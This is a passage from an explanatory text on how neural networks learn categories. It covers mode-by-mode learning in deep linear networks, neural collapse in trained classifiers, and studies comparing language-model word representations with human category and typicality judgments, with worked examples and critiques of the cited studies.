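Although these definitions depend on each other, we can solve them together as two sets of equations. Suppose that a sparrow and a robin both have feathers, fly and sing, while a penguin only has feathers. If we start by treating all three birds as equally typical, the prototype's weights for feathers, flying and singing are 3, 2 and 2. Adding up the weights of each bird's features gives 7 for the sparrow and the robin and 3 for the penguin, so the penguin's typicality is 0.43 of the sparrow's. If we use these values to recalculate the prototype,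 and then use the new prototype to recalculate typicality, the ratio falls to 0.38. Repeating this brings it to 0.37, where it stays. Training a deep linear network solves the equations in a similar way, because it adjusts the weights for items and features at the same time.

An item's categories depend on the whole table, not just on its own features. For example, adding the feature *brightly colored* to the canary and the rose changes the salmon's categories. The animal–plant mode is unaffected, but the two weakest modes change. One now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, and the other separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose.

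When two modes are equally strong, as the last two in the original four-item table are, any mixture of the two also solves the equations. The data therefore do not determine these definitions uniquely in that case, contrary to what Saxe and colleagues say.

Their prototype also differs from an average member. For the animal–plant mode, it has a weight of 0.58 for *move* and −0.58 for *roots*. The weight for *grow* is 0 because both animals and plants grow. The most typical items are farthest along this contrast, so an animal with exaggerated animal features would count as more typical than an average one. Measuring distance from the average, as in the table of sparrows and penguins at the start, would make the average animal more typical.

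### How much structure a category needs

Some groups are too weak for a network to find. Things that are red and cannot swim form a perfectly definite class, but their members have little else in common. Saxe and colleagues calculated how much members must share for their category to stand out in a large, noisy table of *Nₒ* items and *N*_f features. The category contains *Kₒ* of the items, and each member has each of *K*_f shared features with probability *p*. Everywhere else in the table, a feature is present with probability *q*. The coherence of the category is

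*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] × *KₒK*_f / √(*NₒN*_f)

The part in square brackets is the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, it equals 1 if a feature is present 40 percent of the time inside the category and 10 percent of the time elsewhere. When *C* is 1 or less, none of the network's modes matches the category. The network may still memorize every entry in the table, but without forming that category.

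With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of 0.71, so the network does not learn it. Raising *p* from 40 to 46 percent would bring the smaller category over the threshold.

Saxe and colleagues say that a network can easily learn the larger category, but their own formula gives a cosine of only about 0.43 between the feature pattern the network finds and the true one. For a category of 80 items and 80 features, the cosine is 0.88. The formula is exact only for very large tables, but it shows that a category just above the threshold has blurred features as well as graded members.

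### What the theory assumes

The exact solution requires small starting weights. If every mode in the four-item table starts at 0.0001, the three levels reach half strength at times 1.92, 2.82 and 4.61. If they start at 0.1, the times are 0.61, 0.81 and 1.10, so the stages overlap. The two layers must also start at a similar size. Nam and colleagues explain that if one is much larger, it barely changes, and the network learns much as a shallow one does.

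The theory also assumes uncorrelated inputs, as when each item has its own input unit. Real inputs overlap, and this can lead even a network without a hidden layer to learn broad categories first. If all birds share part of their input pattern, the weights from that part change whenever any bird appears, so the network can learn what birds have in common before it learns what distinguishes them.

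Linearity is a more obvious limitation because a linear network, like the delta rule, cannot learn the barking rule. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether nonlinear networks also learn categories in the predicted order.

### The problem of "bird"

People sometimes find a narrower category easier than the broadest one. Shown a picture of a robin, they usually call it a bird, not an animal or a robin. They also learn names like *bird* sooner and recognize them faster. Psychologists call *bird* a basic-level category. The branching tree predicts an advantage for *animal* instead.

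Saxe and colleagues point out that infants make distinctions before they can name things, so the two findings need not conflict. People may also hear some names more often than others, but this cannot be the whole answer, because people often learn the basic level first even in experiments with artificial categories that control for frequency.

They also suggest that basic-level categories may have opposite features, which would strengthen the mode that separates them. In the tree with eight species, the correlation between a bird and a fish is 0.24, as is the correlation between a tree and a flower. If both were −0.24, the squared strength for birds against fish would rise from 1.0 to 2.0, and the one for animals against plants would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The network would then learn to separate birds from fish first.

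Awkwardly, the same rule makes the basic level stronger than the level above it only if a bird resembles a fish less than it resembles a plant. That could be true if we coded living in the air as +1, living in water as −1, and anything else as 0, since the bird and the fish would be opposites and the plant neutral. The basic level's advantage would then depend partly on how the researcher had coded the features.

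### Tests in nonlinear networks and language models

Nam and colleagues describe a test in which a network with a hidden layer of ReLU units had to learn many tasks. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of binary digits contained an odd number of 1s, and some tasks appeared far more often than others. A layered linear model, adjusted to fit only the first task, accurately predicted when the network would learn the rest. However, the linear model's inputs already included the correct answer to each task, so it predicted the timing of learning without explaining how the network solved the tasks. The network also learned the tasks from frequent to rare, not from broad to narrow. The theory covers both orders because frequency helps determine a mode's strength, so a common narrow category can be learned before a rare broad one.

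In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) tested the effect of breadth more directly by training small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, on an artificial language. The language had four broad classes of 40 words each, which always appeared in the same order. Three of the classes had two subclasses each, which limited the words that could appear together, and the last two classes were divided once more. In one training run, the word representations formed the broad categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrow ones by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 other models followed the same order on average, and so did models trained on versions of the language with the classes rearranged.

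Early in training, these models made mistakes much like the flying salmon. After 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most likely words for the last position were exactly the 40 in the correct broad class. But 30 of them belonged to the wrong subclasses and had never followed that kind of beginning in training, and the model ranked some of those 30 above words that had followed it.

In this language, however, the broader classes also helped prediction more. Knowing the broad classes reduces prediction loss by at least 2 bits at each of three positions in a string. Knowing the middle ones reduces it by another bit at two positions, and knowing the narrow ones by another bit at only one. The models may therefore have learned the broad classes first because those improved their predictions most, as Saxe and colleagues' theory would suggest, rather than because they were abstract. Training models on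 a language in which a narrow class reduced loss more than a broad one could separate the two explanations.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) links the order in which models learn categories to singular values in text from simple children's stories. The modes with the largest singular values together distinguished verbs from other words, while modes with smaller singular values added finer distinctions such as tense. The models learned the broader categories faster.

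Evidence from larger models is less direct. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed word representations during the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo3. The representations changed little at first, then moved quickly toward their final positions and leveled off, much like the S-shaped curve of a mode. In Pythia, knowledge of word forms leveled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens of training, while knowledge of word meanings leveled off only after 100 billion. But word form is not a broader category than meaning, so this difference in timing does not test whether broad categories come first.

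In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied categories of English verbs in 450 copies of the language model GPT-2 small, saved over 400,000 training steps. They compared verbs like *give*, where *to the* usually introduces a recipient, with verbs like *go*, where it usually introduces a place. The model's predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 steps before they began to differ among verbs of the same class. For verbs like *speak* and verbs like *spray*, both kinds of difference appeared together. The gap in the first comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers used different measures to detect the two kinds of difference. But the model did not learn the individual verbs first and group them later in either comparison.

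Jian and Manning also built a simple memory that only counted which words occurred with each verb. In this memory, individual verbs became distinct from one another before the verb classes did, so the order in GPT-2 did not follow automatically from the word counts.

Another of Jian and Manning's results does not fit a simple progression from broad to narrow. In *the person that Optimus spoke with*, no noun follows *with*, because *the person* already fills that role. The same pattern applies to many other verbs, but GPT-2 typically began to learn it at step 950 for verbs like *speak* and at step 1,900 for verbs like *give*. They caution that differences in how often constructions occur could explain the order in which the model learned them.

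## Why do trained classifiers gather each class around one point?

As the deep linear network learned to tell a canary from a salmon, its hidden patterns for the two moved apart. Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels all its training examples correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that, during this extra training, the hidden patterns for each class gather around a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. They named this neural collapse.

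They trained 480 networks of three common designs on seven collections of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Every class in a collection had the same number of training images. Training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data, and they recorded the patterns in the last hidden layer along the way.

### Four properties

Let **h** be the last-layer pattern for an image, **μ***ₖ* the average pattern for class *k*, and **μ** the average over all images. Then **m***ₖ* = **μ***ₖ* − **μ** is the position of class *k* relative to the overall average. The output for class *k* is **w***ₖ* · **h** + *bₖ*, and the network chooses the class with the largest output. With *K* classes, four things happen as training continues.

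| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Variation within a class vanishes | **h** − **μ***ₖ* → 0 for every training image of class *k* |
| The class means spread out evenly | all **m***ₖ* approach the same length, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(*K* − 1) |
| The output weights align with the class means | **w***ₖ* → *c***m***ₖ*, with the same *c* for every class |
| The network decides by the nearest mean | the class with the largest output becomes the one with the smallest ‖**h** − **μ***ₖ*‖ |

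The cosine follows from the even spacing. Because the classes are the same size, the vectors **m***ₖ* add up to zero. If we scale them all to length 1 and take the dot product of their sum with any one of them, that vector contributes 1 and each of the other *K* − 1 contributes the shared cosine. The total must be zero, so the cosine is −1/(*K* − 1).

| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Distance between means of length 1 |
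|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 2.00 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° | 1.73 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96° | 1.49 |

Two classes lie at opposite ends of a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The general shape is called a regular simplex. No arrangement can put every pair farther apart, because the squared length of the vectors' sum would then be negative.

### What the labels fix and what training adds

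The network learns to separate the classes that people chose when they labeled the images, but it could do so without gathering each class around a single point. It could label every training image correctly while the patterns for cats filled a large region, as long as none of them crossed the boundary with dogs.

These classifiers give each class a probability and, like language models, are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is −log of the correct answer's probability. A cat labeled correctly with a probability of 0.9 still adds 0.11 to the loss, so training keeps changing the weights even after the network labels every training example correctly.

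The even spacing comes more from how the programmer codes the labels. Labels are usually one-hot, like the codes for Elman's words, so the targets for three classes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting their average turns the first into (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine of −0.5, the value for three classes in the table. The targets therefore already have the spacing that the hidden layer ends up with, although training reproduced it there without anyone setting a target for that layer.

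A table of one-hot labels also has *K* modes of equal strength, because no two classes share an output, whereas the canary and the salmon shared *grow* and *move* in the table of living things. One-hot labels don't make a network separate animals from vehicles before it separates cats from dogs, so any such order must come from the images.

### Why one point is the cheapest solution

A network's last-layer features for an image depend on the image and on all the earlier weights, which makes their final arrangement hard to calculate. Mixon and colleagues simplified the problem in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) by treating each training image's features as free variables that training could set directly to any values. Large networks are flexible enough to make this a reasonable approximation for the images they train on.

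Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, used this model with squared error. For *N* images with patterns **h***ₙ* and targets **y***ₙ*, and with the output weights in a matrix **W**, training minimizes

(1/2*N*) Σ*ₙ* ‖**Wh***ₙ* + **b** − **y***ₙ*‖² + (λ₁/2)‖**W**‖² + (λ₂/2) Σ*ₙ* ‖**h***ₙ*‖²

plus an optional penalty on the biases **b**. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the cost of large weights and large features.

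Suppose that two images of cats give a single hidden unit activations of 1 and 3, that its output weight is 0.5, and that the target is 1. The outputs are 0.5 and 1.5, with squared errors totaling 0.5. If both activations move to their average, 2, both outputs are 1 and the error is 0. The sum of the squared activations also falls, from 10 to 8. Likewise, for any class, replacing the patterns with their average never increases the error, and it reduces the penalty unless the patterns are already identical. At the minimum, each class must therefore occupy one point. This point is a prototype, but it forms because the examples themselves move to their average, not because traces add up as in McClelland and Rumelhart's module.

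A similar argument explains the spacing. Fix the length of every class point at 1 and let the output weights equal the points. The cross-entropy for class *k* is then

log(1 + Σ*ⱼ* e^(cos(*k*, *j*) − 1))

where the sum covers the other classes. If cat, dog and truck are 120 degrees apart, the loss is 0.37 for each. If cat and dog are only 60 degrees apart and the truck is 150 degrees from both, the loss falls to 0.27 for the truck but rises to 0.57 for the cat and the dog, and the average is 0.47. The exponential function rises ever more steeply, so bringing two classes together costs more than moving the third away saves. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, use this property to prove that the simplex is best whenever the layer has enough dimensions to hold one.

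Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties lead to the other two if the output weights are the best possible for those features. Once the class means have equal lengths, choosing the nearest mean is the same as choosing the **m***ₖ* with the largest product with **h** − **μ**, because the squared distance is

‖**h** − **μ**‖² − 2(**h** − **μ**) · **m***ₖ* + ‖**m***ₖ*‖²

and only the middle term differs between classes.

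Training could still get stuck before reaching this minimum. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) shows that it can't get stuck in a worse local minimum in the free-features model with cross-entropy and weight decay. The simplex arrangements are the only global minima, and every other point where the slope is zero has a downhill direction leading away from it.

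The free-features model does not include the images, so it predicts the same collapse for sensible and random labels. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) later proved collapse without assuming free features. Nam and colleagues give an informal explanation based on deep linear networks, in which training from small weights strengthens only the directions needed to fit the labels, so the features have no more dimensions than there are classes.

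### Is a cat nearer to a dog than to a truck?

In the ideal case of complete collapse, every class mean is equally far from every other, so the distances don't show which classes are similar, and hierarchical clustering would find no pair to join first. Elman's tree had branches because *cat* and *dog* occurred before and after similar words, whereas one-hot image labels treat a cat and a dog as no more alike than a cat and a truck. Complete collapse also removes typicality, because every training image of a bird produces the same pattern, which places sparrows and penguins exactly at the prototype.

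Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how much similarity survives by training a network on labels that did not fit the images. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and gave each pair a single label. The patterns collapsed into five evenly spaced clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

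The researchers used a clustering method to recover ten labels from these patterns and trained a simple classifier on those labels. The classifier labeled 93 percent of new images correctly, nearly as many as a network trained on the true labels. The researchers had set the method to look for two groups in each cluster, so the number of classes came from them and not from the data. The smaller clusters remained visible even after 1,000 passes through the data.

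The opposite experiment split each of the ten classes at random into two. The patterns first formed ten clusters that reflected similarities between the images, and later twenty that matched the labels. A tight cluster in a fully trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that its members share anything besides their label.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found the same change over time in small transformers. Each input named a variety of one of two colors and one of four shapes, and the model had to choose among eight unrelated labels such as *red circle*. After 30 passes, inputs that shared a color or a shape had similar patterns. By 10,000 passes, the patterns had moved toward even spacing. Both stages were clearest in the largest models, so a shortage of hidden units did not cause the early similarity.

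Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simpler model that adds up a vector for each input word. Even spacing replaced the similarity only when they scaled every hidden pattern to the same length, so whether a network reaches the ideal arrangement depends partly on its architecture.

Large image classifiers also reflect similarity between classes during training. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained a network on ImageNet and compared the distances between its classes with those in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. The correlation rose quickly during the first 5 passes through the data, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then began to fall.

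Their finished network labeled 79 percent of new images correctly and put 97.7 percent into the right one of three broad groups: animals, artifacts and everything else. So only about one in nine of its mistakes crossed from one group to another, compared with about three in five if the classes had been randomly assigned to groups of the same sizes. But the class means could still have been evenly spaced, because a new photograph of a dog can land near the cats even if the dog and cat means are as far apart as any others.

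Researchers disagree about whether a network's patterns for new images collapse at all. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that a network's patterns for CIFAR-10 collapsed for training images but not test images. According to Yang and colleagues, Galanti and others found in 2021 that collapse extends to new images and even to new classes. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* states that inspections of deep networks and of a region of the visual cortex do not support the idea that each class collapses to a single prototype.

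Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse also improves performance, but their evidence is modest. Between the first pass with almost no training errors and the last pass, accuracy on new images rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in 3 of the 21 combinations of network and image collection, by 2.7 points in the worst case. They also chose the learning rate that gave each combination the best final accuracy, which favors the end of training.

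### Where the even spacing breaks down

A simplex for *K* classes needs *K* − 1 dimensions, so a layer with three hidden units can hold at most four evenly spaced classes. Alcala and colleagues worked out what replaces the simplex when there are at least two more classes than dimensions, and at most twice as many. In three dimensions, six classes are hardest to confuse when they lie at the two ends of three perpendicular axes. Each class has one opposite at a distance of 2 and four neighbors at a distance of 1.41.

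With six classes in four dimensions, several arrangements separate the classes equally well. One is a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite points on a perpendicular line, and another is two triangles in perpendicular planes. The tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss if the network turns small differences between outputs into large differences in probability, and the triangles do if the probabilities change gradually. Both arrangements put some classes closer together than others, but these distances need not reflect similarity. Any two classes can trade places without changing the loss, so the loss in this model doesn't favor putting cats near dogs instead of opposite them.

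This matters for language models, whose vocabularies are usually much larger than the width of their hidden layers. Their classes also differ greatly in frequency, which by itself disturbs the even spacing.

Massion and colleagues proved that each class in their model collapses to one point however the labels are coded, but the even spacing of the points and their alignment with the output weights depend on the coding. Rotating all the target patterns, for instance, leaves the hidden points where they are but rotates the output weights, so the two no longer line up. The researchers could not determine exactly which codings produce even spacing.

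In the table of living things, the targets were features instead of one-hot labels, and the canary's hidden pattern stayed closer to the salmon's than to the oak's. A programmer who wants a network to represent cats as closer to dogs than to trucks can therefore give cats and dogs overlapping targets.

The structure of a task can also override the equal spacing, even with one-hot labels. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. With 97 possible answers, neural collapse predicts a simplex in 96 dimensions, where every pair of answers is about 91 degrees apart. Instead, the output weights lay on a circle in two dimensions, with neighboring answers less than 4 degrees apart. The networks' learned patterns for the input numbers also formed a circle. A circle suits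 this task because adding numbers becomes adding angles, as on a clock face.

Tan and colleagues explain the circle as a trade-off between separating the classes and keeping the weights small. For weight vectors of length 1, the simplex's loss is only about 0.24 lower than the circle's. But the singular values of its weight matrix add up to 96.5, compared with 13.9 for the circle, and weight decay across two successive layers penalizes this sum. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty once the penalty's coefficient exceeds about 0.003. As the number of classes grows, the simplex's advantage in loss stays limited, while its extra penalty grows roughly in proportion to that number.

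These numbers are only a rough guide to a trained network. At the settings in the example, either arrangement would give the correct answer a probability of less than 3 percent. The calculation also compares only two arrangements, so it cannot show that the circle is the best possible one. The circle itself is less in doubt, because several earlier studies of modular addition also found it.

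## Do large language models form the categories that people do?

A photograph of a cat has only one correct label, and long training on such labels tends to push all the classes equally far apart. In text, however, several words can follow the same passage, and passages about similar things tend to share some of those words. A network that predicts text well therefore tends to form similar patterns of activity for similar passages, as Elman's network did for *man* and *woman*.

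Like that network, a large language model learns by predicting the next item, without labels marking which words are nouns or which nouns are animals. It differs mostly in how much it can learn and what it learns from.

Elman's network had one input unit for each of its 29 words, whereas a large language model has one for each of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a token is often only a piece of a word. The name of a rare bird may be split into three tokens that mean nothing on their own, so the model has to combine them before it can treat the name as a bird's.

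Elman's network also had to carry everything it kept from earlier words in a single copied pattern. Transformers use attention instead. At each position, the model compares the current pattern with the one at every earlier position to calculate a weight for each, then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the current pattern. At *eat* in *the lion that the man saw will eat*, the model can draw directly on *lion*, six words back. The model repeats this over dozens of layers, so each token has many hidden patterns instead of one.

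Large language models also train on ordinary text, which mentions categories in statements such as *a robin is a bird*, whereas Elman's sentences never mentioned them. Developers usually train a model further on example answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. This could teach it category distinctions that next-word prediction alone did not.

### From possible next words to categories

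Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use a table to begin explaining how prediction could produce categories. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context, the text that comes before a word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text, and 0 otherwise.

The earlier table of four living things becomes such a table if we turn each feature into a context. The context *the organism that can fly is* has a 1 for *canary* and a 0 for the other three words, while *the organism that can move is* has a 1 for both *canary* and *salmon*.

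The next step is to subtract each column's average, as in principal component analysis. The column for flying becomes 0.75 for *canary* and −0.25 for the other three items. This removes the mode shared by all four items and leaves three modes with strengths of √3, 1 and 1.

Singular value decomposition then gives every word and every context a value on each mode. Multiplying each value by the square root of its mode's strength gives the positions that the theory predicts for the trained vectors.

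| Word or context | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Oak against rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0 |
| salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 |
| oak | −0.66 | 0 | 0.71 |
| rose | −0.66 | 0 | −0.71 |
| *the organism that can fly is* | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0 |
| *the organism that can move is* | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

If we multiply the canary's coordinates by those of the context about flying and add the results, we get 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75, the entry in the centered table. The canary lies 1.41 from the salmon and 1.65 from the oak, the same distances as in the fully trained linear network. Contexts occupy the same space as words. The context about flying lies close to the canary, and the one about moving lies between the canary and the salmon.

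The table records only whether a word can follow a context, not how often it does, because of how the model turns outputs into probabilities. If *canary* follows a context three times as often as *salmon*, the best gap between their outputs is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If *oak* never follows it, the best probability for *oak* is exactly 0, which no finite gap can produce. Long training therefore keeps widening the gap between words that occur and words that don't, until it is much larger than the gaps due to differences in frequency.

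Contexts with the same set of possible next words should therefore end up together. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) reports this result in synthetic data and small samples of real language, after isolating the part of the patterns that the theory describes. If the same words, such as *eat* and *think*, can follow both *man* and *woman*, the theory predicts that this part will be the same for both nouns, even if *eat* is more common after *man*.

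The theory uses the free-features model from the study of neural collapse, so it does not cover how a transformer computes its patterns. It also assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but in most language models they have fewer. Zhao and Thrampoulidis expect a narrower model to keep only the strongest modes, as the small linear networks did, and they found this in a synthetic test with three dimensions and squared error.

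### Finding groups in real text

To see whether the modes match categories that people recognize, Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles). Each context was two to six words long.

The individual modes usually made no sense to a human reader, perhaps partly because a mode can reflect frequency instead of meaning. In a separate demonstration, a network learned to recognize four digits, two with 100 training images each and two with only 10. In the theory, the difference between the common digits has a strength of 3.16, the difference between common and rare digits 2.35, and the difference between the rare digits 1. The network learned to distinguish the common digits first and was still confusing the rare ones with each other at step 55. A strong mode can therefore separate frequent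 things from rare ones that have nothing else in common.

The researchers had more success when they combined modes. They placed two words in the same group if their values had the same sign on each of the five to seven strongest modes. In the stories, this produced groups of past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In the encyclopedia articles, it produced groups of months, numbers and units of measurement.

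The groups also formed a hierarchy. Verbs in the stories split by tense, and the fifth mode also separated forms ending in *-ing* from other present-tense verbs. In a small artificial data set, successive modes narrowed a group from animals to mammals and then to cats and tigers. The modes grouped contexts in the same way, giving *want to* and *like to* the same signs as the infinitives that can follow them.

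They define typicality as the sum of the absolute values of a word's scores on the chosen modes. Like the definition by Saxe and colleagues, this makes the most extreme member of a group its most typical. They didn't compare these sums with human ratings. The sign of a score can also be unreliable when the score is near zero. The oak and the rose score 0 on the mode that separates canaries from salmon, so in a noisy table their scores could be positive or negative by chance.

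Zhao and Thrampoulidis also applied the method to GPT-2 (2019) and found more groups based on meaning. But the full table for GPT-2's training text would have been too large to decompose, so they worked directly from the model's word vectors. The result shows that the vectors contain recognizable groups, but not that the groups came from the table.

The evidence for all these groups is pictures of the 40 highest-scoring words. Five modes allow 32 combinations of signs, and the researchers say that only some contain coherent groups. The evidence includes no score for agreement with human categories and no comparison with randomly chosen directions, so it is hard to tell how many readable groups would appear by chance.

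### Passages that occur only once

Another difficulty is that long passages rarely repeat. The two-to-six-word contexts in these experiments were chosen because they were frequent, so many had several recorded next words. A hundred-word passage usually has only one recorded next word, so its column contains a single 1. If *Mary broke the* appeared once, before *vase*, and *John smashed the* appeared once, before *cup*, their columns would have no next word in common.

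Part of the answer is that a model also trains on the short beginnings of every passage. These do repeat, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue that they provide the missing overlap. The words that passages share may also contribute. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on colors and shapes, and the transformers at first grouped similar inputs, even though each input had only one correct answer. Because the inputs shared words, they also shared weights, and the free-features model leaves out this sharing.

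This early grouping later faded mainly near the output, and it could remain visible in earlier and middle layers after the last layer had moved toward even spacing. Developers also usually train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times, so the early stage is probably the better guide to what large models contain.

### Do the boundaries match?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly with human categories. They digitized three classic sets of human ratings: Eleanor Rosch's ratings of 48 items in 8 categories (1973) and 552 items in 10 categories (1975), and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's ratings of 449 items in 18 categories (1978). People had judged, for instance, that an orange is a better example of a fruit than a squash is.

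The researchers examined more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Most were decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen from 2024. Others were encoders such as BERT (2018), which learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The researchers also included Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. They needed access to the models' internal patterns, so they could not study closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. None of the models is newer than early 2025.

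For each item, the researchers took the model's input vector, which does not depend on context, and the hidden pattern at every layer when the item appeared in the sentence *This is a [word]*. If an item had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They then applied k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, keeping each point close to its group's average. They set the number of groups to the number of human categories.

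They measured the match with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for identical groups. The average was about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating decoders a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe came close to the best layers of modern models. Similarly, Zhang found that simple counts of neighboring words were enough to recover the classes in Elman's sentences.

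The size of the agreement is uncertain, because a detailed table in the same article gives much lower scores for the input vectors. None is above 0.29, so they cannot average 0.45. Qwen1.5-72B, a large model from 2024, scores between 0.02 and 0.03 on all three lists. The table may contain errors, since it includes negative values for unadjusted mutual information, which can't be negative. BERT does better than most decoders in both sets of scores, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

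Choosing the best layer after seeing the results also favors models with many layers, because each layer is another chance to score well by luck. But that would help the large decoders more than BERT, so it can't explain BERT's success.

### Do models have typical birds?

A model could group all the birds together without treating a robin as more typical than a penguin. To test whether models capture typicality, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as *robin* and *bird*, and then the rank correlation between these cosines and the human typicality ratings. The table shows the results for the list of 552 items.

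| Model | Year | Input vectors | Best layer for grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 2013 | 0.35 | (no layers) |
| BERT-large | 2018 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2019 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 2021 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

These correlations are low even compared with the imperfect agreement between sets of human ratings. Uyeda and Mandler's ratings of birds, for example, correlated at 0.71 with Rosch's. The newer and larger models also did worse than Word2Vec, which was trained on far less text.

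Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers best at separating categories are worse at preserving typicality. This is clearly true of BERT and CLIP (a model trained to match images with captions), but less so of the decoders. Of the 24 decoders with results for both kinds of vector on this list, the correlation was higher at the best layer for 13 and lower for 11.

The method may also underestimate the models. The researchers seem to have calculated each correlation over a whole list instead of within each category, judging by which correlations they mark as statistically significant. Suppose that a model's cosines with *bird* are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for a robin, a sparrow and a penguin, and its cosines with *furniture* are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 for a chair, a lamp and a rug. If people rank both sets in the same order, but rate the two items in each of the pairs robin and chair, sparrow and lamp,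 and penguin and rug as equally typical, the correlation over all six items is only 0.48, even though the model orders each category exactly as people do.

Comparing input vectors also puts decoders at a disadvantage. Word2Vec stores everything it has learned about a word in a single vector, whereas a decoder passes its input vector through many later layers, which can work out how words are related. But after *This is a robin*, a decoder has to predict how the text continues, so the patterns in its later layers may have little to do with how typical a robin is. A cosine also doesn't show how the model would answer if someone asked which bird is more typical.

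Even so, the study gives little evidence that a decoder's vectors are arranged around prototypes like those people use. Its results for decoders are weak for both kinds of vector and on all three lists, with only a few exceptions.

### Which side compresses more?

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues adapted the information bottleneck. The original method measures how well a compressed description predicts something else. Their version has nothing to predict, so it measures how tightly the members of each group cluster:

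*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its group's average)

Here *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. The second term is lowest when groups are tight. The researchers set β to 1.

The four words from the first table of hidden activations, *sparrow*, *robin*, *penguin* and *hammer*, show how the measure works.

| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | *L* | *L* if activations are three times as large |
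|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.49 |
| birds apart from the hammer | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| four separate words | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A lower *L* counts as more efficient, and the models' k-means groups had a lower *L* than the human categories at every number of groups tested. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories that preserve more meaning.

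There are good reasons to doubt this contrast. The most serious is that k-means is designed to minimize the average squared distance within groups, which is one of the two terms in *L*, while the human categories weren't chosen to minimize it. People's categories also don't come with activations, so their spread has to be calculated from a model's vectors, and the article doesn't make clear which model's. If a model's vector for *whale* lies near those for fish, k-means can lower *L* by grouping it with the fish. The human category that puts whales with mammals then scores worse, although it better predicts that a whale breathes air and nurses its young.

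Psychologists also chose the items on these lists to study differences in typicality, so the lists were not random samples of human categories. They deliberately included poor examples, such as a bandage as clothing. Adding such items spreads a category out, whichever vectors we use to measure it.

Another problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that multiplying all the activations by three changes which grouping scores best, because *L* adds bits to squared distances. Unless the researchers first put all models on a common scale, differences in *L* between models may partly reflect the size of their activations. Their scores for 13 models trained to follow instructions are consistent with this, since all four Gemma models score between 2.26 and 2.47, while two Llama models with 8 billion weights score 1.32 and 1.35.

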